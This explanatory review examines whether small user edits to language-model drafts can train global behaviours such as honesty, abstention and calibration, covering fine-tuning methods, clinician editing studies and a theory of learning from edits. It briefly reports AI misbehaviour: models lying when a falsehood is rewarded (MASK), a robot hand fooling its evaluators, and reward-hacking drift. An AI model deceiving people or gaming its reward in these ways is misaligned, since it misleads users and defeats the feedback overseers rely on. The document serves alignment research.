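# Can minimal-edit feedback teach global properties such as honesty and abstention?

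## What is edit feedback, and what makes a behaviour global?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. People often edit what it produces. For example, a doctor might correct a drafted note, a programmer might rewrite two lines of code, or a manager might soften an email. Edit feedback is the record of such a change. It consists of the draft, which is the model's original answer, and the corrected version that the person made by editing it. Developers can train the model on these records in the hope that later drafts will need less editing. Many of the edits are small. A minimal edit changes only the spans of text that the editor objects to.

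A behaviour is global when its merit or fault lies in the whole answer, in what the model knew, or in a pattern across many answers, rather than in any one span. Examples include admitting ignorance, refusing a harmful request, claiming too much certainty, and going along with a mistake in the question. It is unclear whether many small corrections can teach a model the global behaviours people want.

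In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), a user supplies a context *x*, the model returns a draft *y*, and the user turns *y* into *y′*. If the user changes nothing, the edit is called empty. The edit cost is the distance between the two texts. The experiments use Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of tokens (words or pieces of words) that turns one text into the other. People make these edits because they need the finished text, such as an email or a note, so the data accumulate without paid annotators.

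One edit can contain several corrections. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinicians' changes to machine-drafted notes, divides edits into atomic edits, each the smallest change that comes from a single intent. Fixing the same misheard drug name in three places is one atomic edit, and shortening a paragraph as well would add a second.

### Four kinds of feedback on one sentence

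Suppose someone asks a model when the public library opened in Little Wenlow, an invented small town. The model's draft reads, "The Little Wenlow public library opened in 1912." The model had no source for the date, and the library opened in 1923.

A reader checks a model's text against the town history and replaces 1912 with 1923. This edit shows where the error is and how to correct it, but not the reason for the change or how the model came up with a year.

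Another reader compares two drafts, the one above and one that offers no date and suggests the county archive, and ranks the second as better. The ranking doesn't show how to fix the weaker draft, beyond supplying the better one, or how much better that one is. Its meaning also depends on the choice set, the options that the reader could have picked. If both drafts had invented a year, the reader could not have picked one that left the date out.

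A critique is feedback in words, such as "You had no basis for that date." It identifies the fault and applies equally to unsupported dates for other small-town libraries. A score is a number or verdict on a single answer, such as two out of five or a thumbs down, and doesn't show which part of the answer earned it.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe a trade-off between how much feedback conveys and how easily people can give it. Corrections take effort and depend on the corrector's skill; in this example, the corrector has to know about 1923. Scores vary between raters. Critiques convey a great deal, but developers have to turn their loose language into a form that a training procedure can use.

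In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) sort feedback along nine dimensions, two of which apply directly to edits. One is intent, which distinguishes feedback that evaluates, such as scores and rankings, from feedback that instructs, such as corrections. The other is granularity. Feedback on text can address a single token, a sentence, a completed task or the system's behaviour as a whole, and an edit is normally at the fine end of that scale.

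### How feedback changes a model

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the library sentence, a model with no information about the year would plausibly spread its probability over many years. The program running the model then picks one at random according to those probabilities and puts it in the same assured sentence that a well-informed model would produce.

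Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's parameters to make each token of the example answers more probable. Training on the corrected library sentence raises the probability of "1923" at that position, and also of the words around it, which present the year as plain fact.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on preference pairs, two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the loss, the quantity that training drives down. For one pair it is:

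$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The better answer is *y*<sub>c</sub> and the worse one *y*<sub>r</sub>, and *g* is an answer's gain, the change in the logarithm of its probability since training began. The model in training is π<sub>θ</sub>, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss depends on the gap between the two answers' gains. The loss falls as the better answer's gain rises relative to the worse one's. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order produce the largest changes. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even when both answers become less probable. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, with the worse answer's probability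 falling further.

In reinforcement learning the model generates answers of its own, and a reward function *r* gives each one a number. That function is often a second model, which developers have trained to predict human judgements. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes drift from the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Casper and colleagues report that without this penalty, models often drift into nonsense that earns a high reward. The reward is usually given for the whole answer, whereas SFT trains on each token. DPO optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model.

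All three methods can use the same edit. The edited text can serve as an example, the draft and the edited text can form a preference pair, and the edit cost can serve as a negative reward.

None of these methods checks whether the model had access to the information behind an edit. Jeong and colleagues found this problem in a commercial product that drafts notes from recorded consultations. Using 30,000 anonymised encounters, they estimate that more than 45% of the notes edited by clinicians contain at least one change that the model's input did not support. These changes may be correct, since a doctor may have seen a test result that nobody mentioned aloud. But the model could not have derived them from its input, and training on them can encourage it to add unsupported details. In their experiments with simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, plain fine-tuning on the edited versions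 increased unsupported content.

### Honesty and the other target behaviours

A statement is correct if it matches the facts. Honesty means saying what one believes and not implying knowledge one lacks. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They also put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement for which the truth is inconvenient. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may no longer hold, but they show that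 honesty can fall as accuracy rises.

This test does not catch the problem in the library draft. A model with no information would probably name a different year each time someone asked, so Ren and colleagues would record "no belief" rather than a lie. But stating flatly that the library "opened in 1912" implies a source that the model did not have. The draft therefore fails the second half of the definition, which concerns implied knowledge and is probably the more important half for edits.

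*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty more broadly, as the capacity to state "what they believe and what is factually accurate". Under that definition, changing 1912 to 1923 makes the answer more honest, whereas under the narrower one it only makes the answer more correct. The narrower definition can be hard to apply, however, because according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers have no working definition of honesty when they cannot see what a model assesses to be true.

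Abstention means not answering because one does not know or cannot do the task. Refusal means not complying because the request is harmful. The field uses these terms more loosely. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) follows an earlier scheme in which abstention has three causes: an unclear question, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) excludes refusals on safety or policy grounds but counts caveats and remarks about a flawed question as abstention.

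The narrower words are useful because the two behaviours require different evidence. An editor can often tell from the request alone that a model should refuse it, but whether the model should abstain depends on the model. The division may be less clean inside the network. For each of the three causes, Itai and colleagues computed the average difference in internal activity between questions that call for abstention and matched questions that do not. When they added the difference for one cause back into the network, the model's rate of abstention changed for the other causes too, which suggests a shared component. They worked mainly with a four-billion-parameter model, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

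A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives a hundred opening dates and says each time that it is 80% sure, about eighty of them should be right.

A false premise is an untrue assumption built into the user's question, as when someone asks why the Little Wenlow library closed in 1950, though it never closed. Under the grading instructions in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a reply is acceptable if it corrects the assumption, rejects it or reframes the question. Models often do none of these. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, left 26 to 42% of false assumptions unchallenged. These models did only slightly better than models without such reasoning, and whether they challenged an assumption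 still depended on how firmly the user worded it.

### Three senses of "global"

A behaviour can be global because the right answer shares almost no words with the draft. Correcting the library's year replaces one word, whereas "I don't know when it opened" replaces nearly the whole sentence, and refusing a harmful request may mean replacing a whole page. Refusal and abstention are the clearest cases, though distance from the draft is a matter of degree. An editor can keep the library sentence and append "but I have no source for that date", which is honest and adds only a few words. Clinicians make similar edits. Jeong and colleagues list adjustments of confidence among the five kinds of change to a note's clinical content. Replies to false premises range from one inserted sentence to a fresh answer.

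Honesty is global for another reason. The right wording depends on what the model has learned, which the text does not show. Suppose two models correctly state that a library opened in 1912. One was trained on several documents that give the date, while the other guessed a plausible year. The first answer needs no edit, but the second should have been marked as a guess. An editor who sees only the text has to treat both answers alike.

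Rankings and scores have the same limitation, because the people who give them read the same text. Casper and colleagues call this general problem partial observability, meaning that people cannot give informative feedback on what they are not shown. They cite a robot hand whose trainers judged it from flat images. It learned to place itself between the viewer and an object instead of reaching for the object, because the two looked the same in the images. A critique that the model had no basis for its date avoids this problem only if the critic has some way of finding that out.

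Only a set of answers can be calibrated. Casper and colleagues give the case of a model that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". It should reply "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. Any one of those replies might look acceptable on its own. Correcting answers one at a time can make calibration worse. Suppose ten answers are each marked as 80% sure and eight are right, so the set is well calibrated. If an editor fixes the two wrong facts and changes nothing else, each edit improves its answer, but all ten answers are now right and still marked as 80% sure, so the stated confidence is too low.

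These senses overlap. The right abstention may lie far from the draft, and it also depends on what the model knows.

Editing can still express such behaviours, because an editor can delete the draft and write anything at all. Misra and colleagues assume in their theory that, whatever the draft, the user has some chance of writing the best possible answer. They also note that current models often produce drafts that need only small changes. Someone with an email to send will tend to make small changes anyway. The question is therefore what models learn from the span-by-span edits people usually make, and how much of any failure is due to editing in particular rather than to judging a model by its text alone.

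## What can an editor express, and what do editors change in practice?

An editor who changes 1912 to 1923 has passed over alternatives such as deleting the sentence or adding a caveat. What the change reveals about the editor's wishes depends on which alternatives were actually available. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) turns this idea into a general model of feedback. The paper is about robots, but most of the model also applies to text.

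The model has two ingredients. One is the choice set, written *C*. Sometimes the learner knows what is in it, as when a person picks one of two answers on a screen, but often the learner has to guess. The other ingredient is the grounding ψ, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. The model needs a grounding because a reward function gives values only to behaviour. The sentence "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, whereas the routes that a robot might take do. The probability that a person picks option *c*\* is then:

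$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

Here *r* is the reward function the learner is trying to infer, and β (unrelated to the β of DPO) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at large β they almost always pick the best option. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update on each pick, giving more credence to candidate reward functions that made that pick likely.

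The denominator covers the whole choice set, so the learner can't learn anything from a choice about a feature that all the options share. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that drives over a rug on its way to a goal. When a person pushes it off the rug, the learner can infer that the robot should avoid the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal, because every available correction also ends there. The same is true of editing the library sentence one word at a time. If every version the editor can choose still gives a year, choosing 1923 is not evidence about whether the model should have given a year at all.

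### Choice sets for text

With answers in place of robot routes, the choice sets and groundings look like this:

| Feedback | What the person could have picked | What the pick stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, read as a correction | Any text within reach of the draft | The edited text |
| Edit, read as an improvement | The draft or the edited text | The text picked |
| Ranking | Any of the answers shown | The answer picked |
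| Critique | Any remark the critic might have made | All answers that fit the remark, equally likely |
| Score (thumbs up or down) | Up or down | Up: the draft. Down: the answer the person had expected |
| Discard ("off") | Discard, or do nothing | Discard: no answer from the model. Nothing: the draft as it stands |

Read as an improvement, the edit implies only that the corrected library sentence is better than the draft, while read as a correction, it implies that the sentence is better than everything else the editor could have written. If the learner assumes the editor could have written any text, it will conclude that the editor prefers a flat "opened in 1923" to "I don't know", even if the editor never considered saying "I don't know". Jeon and colleagues warn that when the choice set is implicit, a wrong guess about it can lead to a wrong reward.

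A thumbs down is also an implicit comparison. There is evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so the rater is judging the draft to be worse than an expected answer that nobody wrote down.

A model can satisfy the same critique in many ways. It could respond to "You had no basis for that date" by saying "I don't know", by marking the year as a guess, or by never answering anything. The formula helps to rule out the last option, because a critic who wanted the model never to answer would probably have asked for that.

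"Off" is the robot's off switch, and pressing it keeps the robot where it is for the rest of the task. Discarding a draft is only loosely similar, because the person may then go without an answer or write one themselves, and those outcomes have different implications for abstention.

### The untouched draft

Suppose a reader leaves the library draft unchanged, and the learner has to infer whether this reader tolerates unsourced dates. A tolerant reader values the draft at 2, a reworded version at 1 and giving no answer at 0. A strict reader values giving no answer at 2, the draft at 0 and a reworded version at −1. Let β be 1, and let the learner start by giving the two types of reader equal probability.

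If the reader can only leave the draft or reword it, the tolerant and strict readers both leave it with probability 0.73, since both prefer it to the rewording by one point. An untouched draft therefore keeps the learner at 50–50 on which kind of reader it has. If the reader can also discard the draft, the tolerant reader leaves it with probability 0.67 and the strict one with probability 0.11, so the same untouched draft makes the learner 85% confident that the reader is tolerant.

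The button also has to take little effort to use. Jeon and colleagues note that their model can include a person's effort. If discarding takes 3 points from either reader, perhaps because somebody then has to write the answer, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.58. The learner's confidence then drops to 56%, which is not much better than with no button.

Jeon and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a learner benefits from taking into account the feedback a person could have given but didn't. A robot had to reach a goal without touching lava, and a simulated person could correct its route or switch it off. One learner used only the feedback it received. A second also took into account the kind of feedback the person had passed up, and it estimated the reward more accurately. For example, when the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, the second learner could infer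 that reaching the goal mattered. But when the person chose between correcting and switching off at random, treating the choice as deliberate made the learner's estimate worse. This is a concern for edits, since someone fixing a draft may never have considered discarding it.

### What editors do when they have to edit

Two collections of human edits were designed so that editors would not discard an answer and start again. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 14,461 edited answers for the chipmaker NVIDIA. One group of annotators wrote critiques, and another edited the answers to follow them. Before editing began, the researchers removed answers that most critics had rated "not helpful", because they thought these would need complete rewriting. They also filtered out unsafe prompts. With both filters in place, the editors never saw the answers most likely to need a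 fresh start or a refusal.

The average draft had 1,643 characters and the average edited answer 1,813. Most of the growth came from programming answers, which gained 782 characters, probably through added comments and code for unusual cases. Answers to general questions gained only 34 on average, but the standard deviation was 758, so many changed length considerably. Length is a crude measure of editing because a complete rewrite can be as long as the original, but Wang and colleagues also report that the edits kept most of the original tokens.

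For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) paid 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by three language models. The paragraphs averaged 205 words, and the writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. Of these edits, 74% were replacements, 18% were deletions and 8% were insertions. Excluding deletions, about 70% of the edits preserved the meaning of the span, according to an automatic similarity measure whose cut-off Chakrabarty and colleagues call fuzzy.

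Their interface encouraged this. A writer selected a span, typed a replacement and assigned the change to one of seven categories, such as cliché, awkward wording or inconsistent tense. No category covered a paragraph that should not have been written, and writers had no way to reject one. They made about ten edits to each paragraph they rated 2 out of 10, compared with 2.4 to each one they rated 10. Someone editing fiction also has little reason to object that the model didn't know something, so the study can't show how often people would make that objection to a factual answer.

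Chakrabarty and colleagues similarly complain that when both answers are poor, rankings still make the annotator choose one, which does little to improve the model. They mention Meta's Llama 3 as an early attempt to include edits when collecting preference data.

### What clinicians do when they can discard

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians in Groningen, the Netherlands, as they sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. For each message, the clinician saw a draft by GPT-4 and chose to start with it or with a blank reply. Clinicians had to open a draft before they could send it.

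Clinicians started 390 replies (42%) from a blank page and 529 (58%) from the draft. But in 302 of those 529, the final text matched less than 10% of the draft on one measure of shared words. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspected that some clinicians had opened the draft by mistake and then deleted nearly all of it. But on a second measure, the typical overlap in the same 302 replies was 58%, compared with 16% for replies that started blank. So clinicians discarded at least 42% of the drafts, and as many as 75% if all 302 replies count as discards. In the remaining 227 replies they kept most of the draft, with a typical overlap of 86%.

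American hospitals report even lower use. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians used an average of 20%, from 11% among primary-care nurses to 44% among primary-care pharmacists.

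The premise that people rarely throw a draft away is therefore false in these hospitals. It looks true in edit data partly because that data omits discarded drafts. A developer who trains only on edited drafts will mostly see drafts that somebody thought worth repairing, and the drafts with a global fault may be among those discarded.

However, discarding a draft is an imprecise signal. Clinicians who started from a blank reply still answered the patient, so they were rejecting the model's answer, not the idea of answering. Ignoring a draft may not mean disapproval either. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* lists possible reasons that include a poor fit with clinicians' routines and the mental effort of reviewing a constant stream of drafts. The New York system wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of those messages got no reply at all.

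Clinicians tend to change little when they work from a draft. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers notes that software drafted from recorded consultations. In the 960 notes with usable data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 15% of the notes unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, so the same small edit may be careful work from one physician and unusually light editing from another.

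Small edits can make substantive changes. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders analysed notes from 200 consultations. They found changes to orders, such as lab tests, in 40% and changes to language style in only 7.2%. One of the five main types of edit adjusted how certain a diagnosis sounded. So editors correct overconfidence span by span, at least in a field where wording matters and they know the evidence.

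### Instructions, effort and anchoring

Small edits have at least three possible causes, each with different implications for training. The first is that editors were asked to make small edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues define an edit as a change to specific phrases, clauses or sentences within a larger text, and they built their interface around that definition. The study's design mostly determined the size of those edits, and other instructions could change it.

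Effort is the second cause, and HelpSteer3 has the most direct evidence for it. In early rounds, many editors ignored the critiques and made changes of their own. When the researchers checked the disagreements, the critics were right much more often than the editors. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors avoided noticing problems that would take a lot of work to fix, whereas critics lost nothing by pointing them out. The bad edits also shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same answers lengthened them by 33. Effort would explain both findings, since deleting is easier than writing, but nobody varied the workload experimentally, so this remains an interpretation.

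If this is right, editors are poorly placed to report global faults, because those faults tend to take more work to fix. Asking someone else for a critique before the edit would help.

But a small edit doesn't always take less effort than writing a new reply. In Groningen, replies that kept much of the draft took a median of 153 seconds in total and replies started from blank took 157, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The slowest group, at 171 seconds, had opened the draft and then replaced most of it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, which concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. One of the researchers, Timothy Burdick, told Today's Hospitalist that this could happen when a physician has to edit 75% of a message. The drafts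 in Groningen were about 50 words long, which a clinician can replace in a minute or two. With a draft of several pages, editing is likely to take much less effort than starting again.

The third cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to what one saw first. An anchored editor might keep a draft's framing even if replacing it took no effort, because no other framing comes to mind. The Groningen replies are consistent with this. Those that kept much of the draft had a median of 54 words, almost the same as the drafts themselves, whereas replies written from scratch had a median of 34. But the clinicians chose when to use a draft, and they may have done so when a longer reply was appropriate anyway.

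Better evidence comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Entering a different category takes no extra typing, so the effort of rewriting can't explain the drop. Less careful inspection of the images might explain some of it. Rating an image also differs from editing prose, where the effect could be weaker or stronger.

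None of these studies separates effort from anchoring in text editing. An experiment could give editors a button that replaces the whole answer with "I don't know". If they still patched drafts that they later agreed had no basis, effort would be a poor explanation. Another experiment could have half the editors write down their own answer before they see the draft.

### Why an answer goes unedited

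An editor may leave an answer unchanged because they approved of it, overlooked it, or had no way to check it. In all three cases, the training record shows only an empty edit.

Inattention is common even among professionals with a lot at stake. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary-care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

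These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an unedited draft contains an error. If the physicians had sent every sound draft unedited, along with 40% of the faulty ones, about one unedited draft in ten would have contained an error, compared with 22% of all the drafts. The share would be higher if they also edited some of the sound drafts, as they surely did. An empty edit is therefore some evidence of quality, but a training method that treats it as full approval will also reinforce a fair number of mistakes. The simulation was small and had an unusually high rate of planted errors, so the exact figure won't transfer to other settings.

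*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, concludes that omissions may be especially difficult to catch because the reviewer has to recognise that something is absent. Failures of honesty can be hard to catch for the same reason. The library draft leaves out the fact that the model had no source, and nothing on the page draws attention to the omission, whereas a wrong year gives the editor something to look up.

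More care doesn't help a reader who has no way to check a claim. Without the town history, a reader can't tell whether 1912 is right, let alone whether the model had grounds for it, and may leave the date in place because they have no better one to offer. An interface could include an "I can't check this" response to distinguish these cases from approval.

Metz and colleagues' framework has room for such information. It treats each piece of feedback as conditional on the person's state, including knowledge and exhaustion, and on what the interface made available. For edits, a developer could log how long the draft was open, whether the editor consulted a source, and whether there was a discard button. Reading time alone would not be enough to interpret an edit. In Groningen, clinicians who kept much of the draft had taken 53 seconds before starting their reply, and those who replaced most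 of it had taken 54.

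## How does an edit become a training signal?

An edit log contains drafts and corrected versions, but a training procedure needs examples, comparisons or numbers. There are several ways to convert the log into these, and each keeps only part of what the editor did.

### Imitating the corrected text

The simplest method is to discard the draft and fine-tune the model on the corrected text. In the library case, the model trains on "The Little Wenlow public library opened in 1923", and nothing marks the year as the word the reader supplied. Most of a corrected text is usually the model's own wording, which the editor merely left in place. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) found that clinicians and scribes correcting machine-written notes changed only about 6% of the tokens.

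Imitation also teaches the model whatever the editor added, whether or not the model could have known it. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on unfiltered edits, the models' summaries came closer to those that clinicians write. But their scores for factual accuracy, on a five-point scale, fell from 3.4 to 1.9, from 2.9 to 2.0 and from 2.3 to 2.1. The researchers then checked each edit against the notes in the model's input and undid the edits that the notes didn't support. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on unfiltered edits. The model trained on filtered edits at least matched the original in nine.

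This filter suits tasks with the evidence in the prompt. The library question comes with no documents, so the filter couldn't check 1923. Undoing the edit would put 1912 back into the training text, and 1912 has no more support than 1923.

### Raising some tokens and lowering others

Yao and colleagues' method, SALT, or sequence alignment (un)likelihood training, is designed to train on the change itself. It aligns the draft with the corrected text and sorts the tokens into kept, inserted and deleted. Training raises the probability *p* of kept and inserted tokens with the ordinary loss, −log *p*, and lowers that of deleted tokens with −log(1 − *p*).

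In their example, a clinician changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The alignment treats "patient" and "aspirin" as kept, and "takes", "one" and "daily" as deleted. The edit reverses the note's meaning, but training still reinforces "aspirin" because the alignment tracks changes in words rather than claims.

Yao and colleagues trained models on 70 edited notes from seven physicians. Compared with plain imitation, SALT raised word overlap with the clinicians' versions from 57.8 to 58.4 on a 100-point scale, and overlap in medical concepts from 61.0 to 62.1. The SALT-trained models reproduced 5% fewer of the words that clinicians had removed, but also 7% fewer of the words they had added. The gains are small, and the models are tiny by current standards.

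In the library sentence, SALT makes 1912 less probable and 1923 more probable. Like imitation, it also reinforces the flat phrasing around the year, and does so twice because "opened in" appears in both texts.

### Treating the draft as the losing answer

A developer can instead train with DPO, using the corrected text as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one. This only assumes that the corrected text is better than the draft, which is useful if the editor fixed only some of the draft's problems.

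The words before the first change contribute equally to both answers' probabilities, so they cancel out of the loss. In the library sentence, only the year and the full stop remain. Training on the pair teaches the model to prefer 1923 to 1912, but does not directly encourage or discourage stating a year.

Yao and colleagues tried DPO on their edits with GPT-2, a small early language model. DPO's best score on word overlap was 0.379, against 0.381 for imitation and 0.394 for SALT. They suspect that DPO works poorly on edits because it penalizes the whole rejected text, most of which the editor had kept. That could be true of the words after the first change, but not of those before it, which cancel out when DPO compares the two texts.

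### Treating the edit as a cost

The fourth conversion keeps only the size of the edit. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) gave a model the goal of minimising the total amount of editing over a series of requests. They did not change the model's parameters, and instead had it infer a written description of the user's taste. A developer could also train on edit size directly, for example by fitting a second model to predict how much a user will change a draft, then using reinforcement learning to favour drafts with small predicted edits.

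Edit distance doesn't show which words changed or what replaced them, and it treats all words as equally important. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a related reward that measures closeness to a fixed target text rather than to a user's edit. To calculate it, the number of character changes needed is divided by the length of the longer text, and the result is subtracted from 1. With the corrected library sentence as the target, the draft needs two changes in 48 characters and scores 0.96, even though its only informative word is wrong. A response that admitted not knowing the answer would score far lower.

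The conversions also treat an untouched draft very differently:

| Conversion | Reader changes 1912 to 1923 | Reader leaves the draft alone |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Raises the whole corrected sentence | Raises the whole draft |
| SALT | Raises 1923 and the kept words, lowers 1912 | Raises the whole draft |
| Preference pair | Raises 1923 relative to 1912 | No effect |
| Edit cost | Small penalty for the draft | No penalty, the best possible result |

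The preference pair is the safest of the four training signals because readers leave drafts alone for many reasons besides approval. Under the edit cost, an invented claim that nobody can check scores as well as a true one.

### When does editing lead to the best answer?

Misra and colleagues give a theory of when the three conversions other than SALT work. In their setup, the model first trains on a log of edits and is then deployed, where the aim is to keep the edit cost low. They model the user as a probability distribution *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*), the chance that someone who sees draft *y* in context *x* edits it into *y′*.

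They compare each trained model with an ideal one, π<sub>⋆</sub>:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *c*(*x*, *y*) is the expected edit cost of an answer, and β sets how closely the ideal model stays to the original model, π<sub>ref</sub>. The ideal model favours answers that readers tend to leave alone. If readers never edit unsourced dates, this definition does not penalise them.

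The theory makes two assumptions about the user. One is the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

Using DPO on draft-and-edit pairs is justified by the assumption that if the ideal model gives one answer nine times the probability of another, users are nine times as likely to edit the worse answer into the better one as the reverse. The pairs then follow the same statistical pattern that DPO assumes for ordinary rankings.

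The other assumption is that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some probability γ<sub>min</sub> of producing the best answer, which is the one that has the highest probability under the ideal model. The probability can be small and vary between prompts, but it can't be zero.

Together these give the contraction lemma. Let *q*∘π be the distribution of texts that results when users edit the answers of a model π. Then

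$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_\star \rVert_{\mathrm{TV}} \le (1-\gamma_{\min})\, \lVert \pi - \pi_\star \rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

The bars denote total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The lemma holds because, in a share γ<sub>min</sub> of cases, the user reaches the best answer whatever the draft, so the model's faults can remain only in the other cases. If γ<sub>min</sub> is 0.2, one round of editing leaves at most 80% of the original distance. Ten rounds leave at most 11% if the model learns each round's edits perfectly and users then edit its new drafts.

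The three theorems say how much data each conversion needs:

- **Imitation** copies the edited texts, so it can't do better than one round of editing. More data brings the model closer to those texts, but an error of roughly (1 − γ<sub>min</sub>) times the original distance can remain.
- **DPO** has no such remainder and doesn't depend on the size of γ<sub>min</sub>. It relies on the balance equation, and it needs far more data if the pairs in the log cover the relevant answers poorly.
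- **Reinforcement learning on the edit cost** needs neither assumption about the user, but it needs more data when the cost is hard to predict or when the original model rarely writes the answers that the ideal one favours.

That last condition matters for abstention. The theorem's data requirement grows with the average of (π<sub>⋆</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>)² over the original model's answers. Suppose the ideal model outputs "I don't know" for some question 90% of the time. The average is about 1.6 if the original model outputs it half the time, but about 810 if it does so once in a thousand answers.

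### Strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues tested the theory on summaries and emails, with a language model playing the user. Each type of document had a hidden list of preferences, such as bullet points or a second-person narrative. A strong user edited the draft to satisfy the whole list, while a weak user edited it to satisfy only some of the items. The same final text would satisfy both, but the weak user moves towards it more slowly, which corresponds to a smaller γ<sub>min</sub>.

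The logs had 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails. Every test used the strong user, whichever user had produced the training edits. The table gives the average edit cost as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better:

| Training method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
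| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The results for imitation fit the theory fairly well. It reduced the amount of editing on summaries by nearly half with strong editors but barely at all with weak ones. The difference was small on emails.

DPO did better than imitation with weak editors, as the theory predicts, but it did worse than no training when strong editors edited summaries. Misra and colleagues report that models trained with DPO, alone or combined with imitation, tended to repeat text until they hit the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output. They did not run reinforcement learning, which they considered hard to implement.

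All the hidden preferences concerned style. No user objected that the model didn't know something or wanted it to decline to answer. Style also suits small edits, because each change, such as adding bullet points or making the tone warmer, helps by itself.

### If editors never write "I don't know"

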